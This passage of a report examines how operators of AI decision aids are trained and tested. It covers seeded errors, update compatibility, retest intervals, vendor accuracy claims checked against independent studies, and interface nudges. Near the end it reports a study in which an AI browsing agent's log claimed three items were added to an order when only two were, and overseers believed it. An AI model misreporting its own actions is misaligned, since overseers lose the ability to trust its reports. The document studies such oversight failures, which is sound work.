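Projection probably keeps people alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer. People then remained willing to say "yes" when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. But this was a laboratory experiment, and airports can't easily check whether projection helps screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through.

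A screener's score on projected images doesn't measure how well she would detect a weapon unlike those in the image library. Some projections also look slightly artificial, so she may learn to spot the projection rather than the gun. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the United States had been using projected images for years. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, so they don't show that the X-ray scores were wrong, only that good scores on one part of a job don't guarantee good performance on the rest.

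Threat image projection was also designed to test how well screeners spot threats, not how much they rely on an aid. Many newer machines mark suspicious objects automatically. If the software marks the projected gun, a screener may catch it just by following the mark. To measure over-reliance, the airport would have to project some weapons without a mark and put some marks on harmless objects, then score the two cases separately.

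### Seeded errors in hospitals and the armed forces

No hospital or military force appears to have published results from planting wrong AI advice in routine live work. A partial equivalent in UK breast screening, a scheme called PERFORMS, regularly tests mammogram readers on difficult cases whose correct answers are known. But the readers know it's a test, and the scheme began as a check on their own reading, not on how they respond to AI.

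Warships can feed simulated aircraft and missiles into their real consoles for training. These exercises are announced because a crew that mistakes a simulated missile for a real one might open fire.

To test radiologists, a hospital could add an old case to the reading list, along with the wrong output the aid originally gave for it. It shouldn't put false advice on a current patient's scan, since a clinician could act on it before anyone intervened. With an old case, the diagnosis is already known, and the software can reveal the test as soon as the radiologist signs her report, before the report reaches anyone's records. If one case in every 100 were a test, reading time would rise by about 1%. Staff should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not when.

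That wouldn't work for a colonoscopy, where the endoscopist is examining a patient in the room. But the Polish trial already had a system that turned the AI off on certain dates. A hospital with such a schedule could track unaided detection, with the drawback described above, if it compared similar patients and collected enough cases. Budzyń and colleagues could not judge individual endoscopists reliably from three months of data, so a monthly ranking would mostly reflect chance.

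### When the software changes

People can become less accurate after an update that makes their aid more accurate. In an invented example, a team of radiographers uses an aid on 1,000 chest X-rays. They have learned that the old version often fails when patients are lying down, so they catch 90% of its errors on those images but only 20% on the rest. They never reject correct advice.

| | Patient lying down | Other X-rays | Total |
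|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: errors by the aid | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Old version: errors the team misses | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New version: errors by the aid | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| New version: errors the team misses | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The aid's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, but the team's falls from 98.8% to 98.3%, even though the radiographers are no less skilled or careful. If they learned to catch 90% of the new errors too, only 3 errors would get through, so the update is worth having if it comes with training.

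Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, where some updates that improved an AI made the people working with it perform worse. They proposed a measure of how well a new version fits what its users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version was right on all 20 of the "other" X-rays that the new version gets wrong, and that it also made all 10 of the new version's errors on patients lying down. The new version is then right on 930 of the 950 X-rays that the old version got right, so compatibility is 97.9%. A score of 100% would mean the update introduced no new errors. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can train a new version to avoid new errors, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

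A hospital can calculate this itself by running both versions on a few hundred stored cases with known answers before the update goes live. Somebody should then look at the new errors one by one, because the percentage doesn't show whether they share a pattern that staff could learn, such as missed fractures behind the heart.

Retraining should depend on what has changed, not on whether the supplier calls the update major. These are reasonable triggers:

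- The new version makes a kind of error that the course didn't cover, even if it makes fewer errors overall.
- The supplier or the hospital changes the threshold for an alert, which trades false alarms for misses or the reverse.
- The hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. The aid's errors may then move although the software is the same.
- Staff start missing more seeded errors, or rejecting more correct advice, than they did when they qualified.

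An update that only moves a button needs no more than a notice. If an update introduces a new kind of error, an hour of practice on examples and then a short test on similar cases may be enough. The trainer should also tell staff which old weaknesses have been fixed, or they may reject advice that is now usually right.

### How often to retest

Most retesting intervals are set by convention. The American reactor operators described earlier take an operating test every year. Airport X-ray screeners in the EU must renew their certification at least every three years, and American pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. The differences between these jobs don't explain those particular intervals. Resuscitation certificates from the American Heart Association last two years, although studies have repeatedly found that the skills decline within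 months.

Proposals for AI aids are even vaguer about how often to test operators. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) recommends "periodic" tests with the AI off but gives no interval. It cites American aviation guidance that pilots should maintain manual flying skills.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. A nurse who works through an outage every month may therefore need fewer unaided tests than one whose system never fails. But none of the colonoscopy studies compared different retesting intervals, and their results conflict on whether any skill is lost.

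An employer could use its own staff's test scores to decide how often to retest them. Suppose radiographers catch 84% of seeded errors on average when they qualify, the average falls by 2 points a month, and the pass mark is 70%. The average would reach the pass mark after seven months, but by then half the staff would be below it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, about one radiographer in 11 would be below the pass mark after three months. A department that finds this acceptable could retest every three months, and one that finds no decline could wait longer. Because every test is also practice and can slow the decline, the employer would need to test different people at different times after the course, or use new cases each time.

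## How do vendor demonstrations compare with independent assessment?

An employer preparing operators to use a decision aid has to know how often the aid is wrong and on what kinds of cases. Before the aid is in use, most of that information comes from the vendor. Outside testers have confirmed some vendors' figures and contradicted others. Even an accurate figure can mislead operators if the vendor tested the aid on cases unlike the ones they handle.

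### Four kinds of evidence

A vendor can stage a demonstration or run its own study. Independent assessors can test the tool alone, by comparing its output with the right answers, or with the people who will use it. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| | Staged demonstration | Vendor's own study | Outside test of the tool alone | Outside test with operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | Vendor | Vendor, often from a few partner sites | Assessor, often every case in a set period | Assessor |
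| Who uses the tool | Vendor's staff or invited users | Nobody, or people the vendor recruits | Nobody | Operators like those who will use it at work |
| Comparison | Often none | Vendor's choice | The right answers, or another tool | Similar operators without the tool |
| Measure | Speed, or a few successes | Vendor's choice | Assessor's choice, usually accuracy | Operators' decisions, sometimes outcomes |
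| What the public sees | A video or press release | A summary, sometimes a paper | Usually a paper | Usually a paper |

A demonstration shows a buyer how the tool works and whether it would suit the job, but not how often it fails. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself while software from Omnilert was scanning the school's camera footage for guns. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), Omnilert confirmed that the shooter hadn't brandished the pistol in view of a camera running the software. A demonstration in which someone holds a gun up to a camera wouldn't have revealed that the software could miss a gun kept out of view.

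An independent test of a tool alone shows its errors more fairly than a vendor demonstration, but it can rank the less helpful of two tools first. Suppose tool A marks 90 of 100 tumours and tool B marks 85. Radiologists find only 2 of the 10 tumours that A misses, because they are faint, but 9 of the 15 that B misses, which are easier to see. If the radiologists also accept every correct mark, they catch 92 tumours with A and 94 with B.

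Some tests fall between vendor demonstrations and independent assessments. In July 2026, Thruvision (2026), a British maker of walk-through scanners, announced results from a test that used a method set by the National Protective Security Authority, the British government's technical authority on physical security. The authority was confident that the company had followed the method and that the results were accurate, but it doesn't set a pass mark or endorse products. Buyers can get the results, but Thruvision didn't include a detection rate in the announcement.

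### How the mix of cases changes the result

A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises an alarm on 90% of positive cases (those with a tumour or a weapon, for example) and raises none on 90% of negative cases. Suppose the vendor tests it on 1,000 cases, half of them positive, but only 2% of the cases operators see at work are positive.

| | Vendor's test | Daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 20 |
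| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Positive cases missed | 50 | 2 |
| Share of silences that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

The share of alarms that are right is called the positive predictive value. If p is the share of cases that are positive, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

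The vendor needn't have been dishonest. If only 2% of cases are positive, it would take 5,000 cases to include 100 positive ones, so testers often add more. But an operator who practises on the vendor's cases will learn that nine in ten alarms are correct and that one in ten cases without an alarm is positive. At work, where positive cases are rarer, she will then act on alarms too readily and waste time searching cases that the tool has correctly passed.

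Experience may only slowly correct an operator's overestimate of a tool's reliability. Suppose she meets 100 alarms in training, 90 of them correct, and gives them the same weight as alarms at work. Her first 50 alarms at work, spread over about 430 cases, include about 8 correct ones. If somebody tells her which alarms were false, she has now seen 98 correct alarms out of 150, and would put the tool's reliability at 65%, about four times the true figure.

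She also needs to learn to treat an alarm as a reason to look closely. Acting at once may make sense when nine alarms in ten are right, but here fewer than one in six are. A trainer can still use plenty of positive cases to teach people what the tool's errors look like, but should then give them a session with the local mix of cases. In 200 cases, 2% of them positive, an operator would get about 23 alarms, of which three or four would be right.

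EFF, a digital-rights group critical of the technology, reports that Evolv's weapon scanners produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans during a New York subway trial. They found 12 knives and no guns. Although only about 4% of the scans led to a false alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere. They may not be, because a vendor's positive cases can be easier to recognise than a particular hospital's, and the vendor's negative cases can be healthier.

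### Epic's sepsis models

Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, sells hospitals software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most decision aids and reached different conclusions about its two versions.

Vendors usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documentation for the first version of its model, released in 2018, gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

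In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. They used the hospital's alert threshold, which Fierce Healthcare reported was within Epic's suggested range. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics, so in most of the others the alert added little to what staff already suspected.

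Epic and the researchers measured somewhat different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and clinically unhelpful. The first version of the software also used antibiotic orders to make predictions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and a test that counts this as a successful prediction credits the software with the doctor's judgement.

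The Epic sepsis model did poorly at Michigan and also at nine other hospitals, where its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Company staff told researchers in an online meeting that it had scored 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The first version, running in the background at the same sites, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The same lead researcher had earlier found the first version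 inadequate, which makes this confirmation of the company's figures more convincing.

Part of the agreement may come from a shared definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 study, explains that the second version of Epic's model was trained using a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used in their test.

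Most of the new version's alerts are still false. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a nurse who changes hospitals can't assume that a score of 30 means the same thing at both. The AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common sepsis is.

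The model also updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and it performs worse when researchers judge each score separately. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, reports an AUROC of 0.86 when measured per patient but 0.62 per prediction. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

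The good result calls for caution for two other reasons. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the test doesn't show how it performs without that step. Sepsis-3 also relies partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. However, sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

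### Other Epic models

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) compared Epic's figures with those in 22 outside studies. The table gives AUROCs and adds the second sepsis model from Wong and colleagues' study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 (4 health systems) |
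| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (7 studies) |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (1 study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (5 studies) |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (3 studies) |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 (3 studies) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (2 studies) |

Epic's figures were accurate for the first three models and nearly accurate for the fourth. For the other three, they were too high by at least 0.11, so a buyer can't correct a vendor's claims by subtracting a fixed amount.

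Some of these comparisons may be unfair to Epic. Two of the three outside studies of its model for predicting death included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk because many are seriously ill. Those studies found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

### Radiology products

For many products, a buyer has no outside figure to compare with the vendor's. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 AI products on the European market in March 2023. They found at least one for 66% of the products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. EU law requires vendors to have clinical evidence before selling such a product, but doesn't require them to publish it.

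The researchers also sorted the studies by what they measured. Of the 421 papers added since the 2020 survey, 57% tested only the software's accuracy. Only 24% looked at anything beyond the software, such as radiologists' performance with and without it, treatment decisions, costs or patients' health. The share of papers with no ties to the vendor was 45%, down from 49% in the earlier survey, but the fall could be due to chance.

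A newer survey, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), found 16 products for analysing lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. The survey found 60 studies of the other ten. Of these, 15 examined how the software affected radiologists' diagnoses, one examined treatment decisions, and none measured whether patients did better.

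Only 24 of the 60 used scans from lung cancer screening. Most people who attend screening are healthy, so accuracy in other patients may not reliably predict how many alarms will be correct in screening. Germany nonetheless adopted rules in 2024 that require computer-assisted detection on every lung-screening scan.

The lack of a study doesn't show that a product is bad. Antonissen and colleagues also point out in their earlier survey that large breast-screening trials, including the Swedish one described above, appeared after their cut-off date. Breast imaging has better evidence than other fields, so a hospital buying a tool for brain scans shouldn't expect similar evidence.

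### Accuracy claims and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that mislead buyers, and two of its recent cases concern the accuracy of AI tools.

Evolv's walk-through scanners were in more than 800 American schools when the agency took the company to court in November 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. (The FTC didn't specify in its announcement whether this was a share of the people scanned or of the alarms.)

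Evolv had also advertised an outside test. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson said in a statement that the case included a second count of deception, over a sports-security centre's report that Evolv had presented as the work of a "fully independent third party". NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version in which the scanner did relatively well, but not a 52-page version showing that the scanner had detected most guns but only 58% of knives. An outside test helps a buyer only if the buyer can see all the results.

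The FTC and Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), both parties agree to an order that forbids Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or any test results. Evolv told Gizmodo that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv gained 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026.

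Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing. An editor who trusted the advertised figure when checking blog posts would have been relying on a tool about as accurate as a coin toss. An FTC order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, now requires the company to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim it makes about the product.

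Such claims can influence operators as well as buyers. The West Point cadets described earlier changed their answers more often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested.

### Military exercises and operational tests

The US Air Force runs two-week exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies build AI tools for the crews who direct air battles. In the second exercise, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built software to match a target with a suitable aircraft and weapon. The developers watched crews work without AI and designed their tools around what they saw. Crews with and without the software then competed.

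The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* compares two accounts of the exercise. In an Air Force press release, a colonel said it had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Major General Robert Claude, who took part, said the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team had produced three in 16 minutes. But he added that some of the software's options weren't viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude partly blamed the short preparation time and said people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

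How much the software helps depends on how long those checks take. It finished about 950 seconds sooner than the crew, so operators would lose that lead if they checked all ten options and spent more than 95 seconds on each. But they could stop at the first good option, and the crew's own three plans might also need checking. Claude didn't give the share of options that were viable, so we can't tell from his figures how much time the software saves after checking.

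DASH is more informative than a staged demonstration because the Air Force supplied the crews and included a comparison without AI. But it wasn't an independent assessment, since the organisers were developing and publicising the technology.

American law sets a higher standard for major weapons programmes. Before full production, they must go through operational testing with typical military users in realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in roles they would have in combat. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans and reports the results to Congress. Outside tests with operators follow the same principle, but many decision aids are smaller software purchases that the rule doesn't cover.

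The director's office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did and that the change would save about $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies conduct most of the trials, but an office of 46 will probably have little time to examine how operators use software outside its legal duties.

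### The case for vendors' own tests

Vendors can test on a scale that few outsiders can match. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate its first sepsis model. That is ten times the number of hospitalisations in the Michigan study. A vendor can also see inside its software, try hundreds of settings and correct faults before anyone buys it.

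A vendor's engineers know things that outsiders may overlook. Epic advised researchers to ignore the second sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. An assessor who didn't know this would have underrated the model. But following the advice removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases from the test, depending on the site. Nurses would have had no reliable prediction for those patients, so a fair report needs to give both the accuracy and the exclusions, as Wong and colleagues did.

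Independent tests are slow. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had been on sale for more than three years before the four-site study appeared, and the review by Patel and colleagues covers mostly first versions. The old results are still useful, because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. But when a product changes every few months, a paper may describe software that nobody uses any more.

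Tests with operators are expensive as well. If 30 radiologists each read 100 scans with the tool and 100 without it, at two minutes a scan, they spend a total of 200 hours reading. Researchers therefore tend to use few people or few cases. The autism study described earlier included only ten decisions with wrong advice, too few for a buyer to learn much from. Many outside studies also come from large teaching hospitals, whose patients tend to be sicker than those in a small town.

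An assessor's independence removes one reason for bias but doesn't guarantee a good test, because independent assessors have interests of their own. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make products look better than they are. Researchers can also be more likely to publish when a popular product fails, because that makes a more striking paper.

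### What a buyer can find out

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by running the tool silently, so that it processes local cases without showing staff its output. Patel and colleagues recommend this as a minimum before clinical use. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, monitors new tools in the background for months before showing their alerts to a small group of physicians, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*.

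A silent trial could work like this:

1. The hospital decides what counts as a positive case, which alert threshold to test and what result would be good enough.
2. The tool processes every eligible case for several months, while patients receive their usual care.
3. Experts establish the right answers from later results, without seeing what the tool advised.
4. Analysts count the misses and the false alarms per shift. They also check whether each correct alert came before or after staff had noticed the problem themselves.
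5. A trainer collects the wrong outputs and sorts them by type.

Alerts may have changed what doctors ordered in the four-site sepsis study, but they can't here because nobody sees them. The results also reflect the hospital's own case mix without any calculation.

The trial has to be large if positive cases are rare. If 2% of cases are positive, a trial of 2,000 cases would include 40 positives. If the tool caught 36 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 77% to 96%. With 10,000 cases and 180 of 200 positives caught, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. A small hospital could pool its results with similar hospitals nearby, as long as it also looked at its own cases separately.

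The next step is to test local operators with and without the tool, using seeded errors under the conditions described in the section on the final test. The silent trial supplies realistic errors, but few of them are misses. In 5,000 cases, the tool from the earlier calculation would give 490 false alarms and 10 misses. The hospital could collect more misses by running the tool on old scans with a confirmed diagnosis. At 90% sensitivity, the tool should miss about 30 out of 300 such scans.

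The hospital should take both steps before it is committed to a contract. Evolv's school customers generally had multi-year contracts, and some gained the right to cancel only through the FTC settlement. A buyer can ask at the start for the right to cancel if the tool fails the local trial, and for notice of every update.

### Who should train and mark the operators?

Vendors often supply training with the product, and using it makes sense. They know how the software works and may have collected errors from hundreds of customers, including rare ones that a single hospital would never see. The employer should ask for those cases and build them into the course.

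The vendor knows less than the hospital about the local job, though. TechTarget reports that the Mayo Clinic asks clinicians who try out new tools what training their colleagues will need, and uses their advice to translate vendors' materials into terms that fit clinical practice. A hospital could similarly have the vendor's staff explain what the tool measures and where it is known to fail, and have its own trainers run guided practice on errors from the silent trial.

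Vendors have a conflict of interest when they grade operators' training, because they benefit when operators use their products more. If a vendor graded operators by how many alerts they accepted, those who accepted every alert would get the highest marks. Even hospitals can mistake greater use for better use. NYU Langone's chief health informatics officer told TechTarget that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the screen showed how the tool had weighed the evidence. That may be an improvement, but only if the alerts they stopped dismissing were right.

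The vendor shouldn't choose the test cases, set the pass mark or decide who passes. The employer is better placed to do this, and the EU's AI Act will make it responsible for assigning competent people to oversee high-risk systems. But a ward short of nurses also has a reason to pass everyone, so somebody outside the department should mark the test, or at least check a sample of the results.

A regulator provides that outside check for the reactor operators described earlier, but most decision aids have no equivalent. Hospitals that use the same product could share test cases and assess one another's staff. This would also give them enough results to see whether different groups of nurses miss the same errors.

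## When does changing the tool or the job do more than training?

Training helps only if operators could catch the aid's errors with the time, information and authority they have at work. Suppose a welfare officer gets an aid's recommendations on 120 benefit claims in an eight-hour day. She needs 12 minutes with the claimant's file to check one properly, so she can check 40 and has to accept the other 80 unread. If six recommendations are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, she will catch two on average, even if she spots every error in the files she reads.

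A course could help the operator catch more errors only by teaching her where they tend to occur. If the errors have no pattern, her employer would do better to change the software. Showing the relevant page of the file beside each recommendation might halve the time each check takes, and she would then catch four errors instead of two.

### The case against relying on the operator

Governments often allow an algorithm on the condition that a person makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend this, 23 of them laws or bills. The documents cover tools such as the risk scores that judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. Green argues that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably.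 Having a person nominally in charge then makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools, and for agencies and vendors to blame front-line staff for the results.

A serious objection to training is that it can't give an operator the time or information she needs to catch an aid's errors. Those errors may be rare, and a language model's errors are as fluent as its correct answers. Checking an answer can take as long as doing the task from scratch, and the employer may have bought the aid to save that time. Training also leaves a record that the operator knew about automation bias, which her employer can cite when she misses an error.

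Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when she takes the blame for a failure she could do little to control. Her taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

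Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recommended paying more attention to how people and machines interact, but also claimed that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that they had wrong information and worked in a plant whose managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident.

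The operators also overrode a machine that was working correctly, so a warning about trusting automation too much would have been the wrong lesson. Teaching them when to leave the pumps alone might have helped, but a water gauge would have shown them the problem directly.

### How defenders of oversight reply

Green's objection sets a high standard, as does Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. Operators don't need to catch every error, as long as they prevent enough harm to justify the check.

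In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Each is harder than the one before, and some jobs need only the easiest. For example, a nurse who takes over during an outage doesn't have to be better than the alert system at spotting sepsis.

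Gaube and colleagues call for trained staff with enough time, clear responsibilities and the power to intervene. But their paper is a framework, not a trial, and they concede much of the objection. They write that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that a bad design can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, cites aviation as grounds for hope. Pilots learn how each mode of the automation can fail, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand now and then. This is a good precedent for training, but a pilot's job also provides instruments to check the automation against, which a welfare officer may not have.

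Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after it has published evidence that its form of oversight works and has won public approval. Before switching on an aid, a hospital could apply the same principle by testing whether its operators catch deliberately planted errors. If they fail, it shouldn't assume that a longer training course will fix the problem.

### A traffic light for AI advice

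*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, reports the most relevant trial of a design change. Its 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

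The trial's registration describes how the researchers planned to set the light:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software takes the average of the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

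For example, if the stated accuracy were 90% and the models gave ratings of 95%, 80% and 65%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The difference was a little over half the 14-point gap between the two groups in the same team's earlier trial, but that trial involved different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT.

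The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. If the aid were wrong in 5% of cases instead of half, the same gain in those cases would raise the average by less than one point. That could still be worthwhile, since those are the patients the aid would otherwise harm.

A higher score doesn't prove that the physicians became better at telling good advice from bad. When half the advice is wrong, being more suspicious of all of it can also raise scores, as it did for the airport screener in the earlier example. The trial also tested the stated accuracy and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

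The light was in effect a second aid that checked the first, and its value depends on how many of the first aid's errors it flags. In the invented example below, a physician sees 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. Without the light, she catches half the errors. With it, she looks harder at red cases and catches 90% of the errors in them, but she relaxes on the other cases and catches only 30% of the errors in those.

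| | Errors marked red | Errors not marked red | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | | | 5 of 10 |
| Good light | 8 | 2 | 7.8 of 10 on average |
| Poor light | 3 | 7 | 4.8 of 10 on average |

The poor light leaves her slightly worse off than no light would. With these catch rates, the light helps only if it marks more than a third of the errors. If it also marks too many correct recommendations, she will stop paying attention to it.

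The rating may have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. A language model that knows the right diagnosis can probably spot an error that a researcher planted. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one and rate it highly. One of the three raters was a GPT model, like the one giving the advice. Agreement between machines can persuade people even when the machines are wrong, as it did in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

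Everyone in the trial received training. The registered plan required at least 10 hours of it, including practice in evaluating a model's answers. The result therefore measures what the ratings added to training. It can't show whether the ratings would work without training, or whether they would do more than a better course. A hospital could test this by giving some staff the ratings, some an extra course, some both and some neither.

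### Deciding first, clearer displays and second opinions

Other design changes have had mixed results. One of the oldest is to make people decide before they see the advice. A trainer can ask for this in practice sessions, but software can enforce it every day by hiding the advice until the operator has entered an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down on a task about ingredients in meals: having them decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer that adopts one should expect complaints.

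Deciding before seeing the AI's output should also help with omission errors, because a radiologist who has to search a scan before she sees any marks can't take the absence of marks to mean the scan is clear. But ten extra seconds on each of 300 scans adds 50 minutes to the day, and an operator in a hurry may enter an answer without much thought. The rule also can't work for a ward alert system, which exists to call a nurse to a patient she isn't looking at.

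A clearer display may save time without making people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that used a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent kept a long log of its actions. In one test, the log recorded three items added to an online food order, and a participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another, people and the agent together got the savings from an aquarium's annual passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

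The researchers then tried three summaries of the log. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified this by saying the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart makes that mistake easier because it shows a sensible plan but not the error in carrying it out.

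The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Only 12 people took part, so the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a reason for employers not to judge a new design by how fast staff work and how sure they feel.

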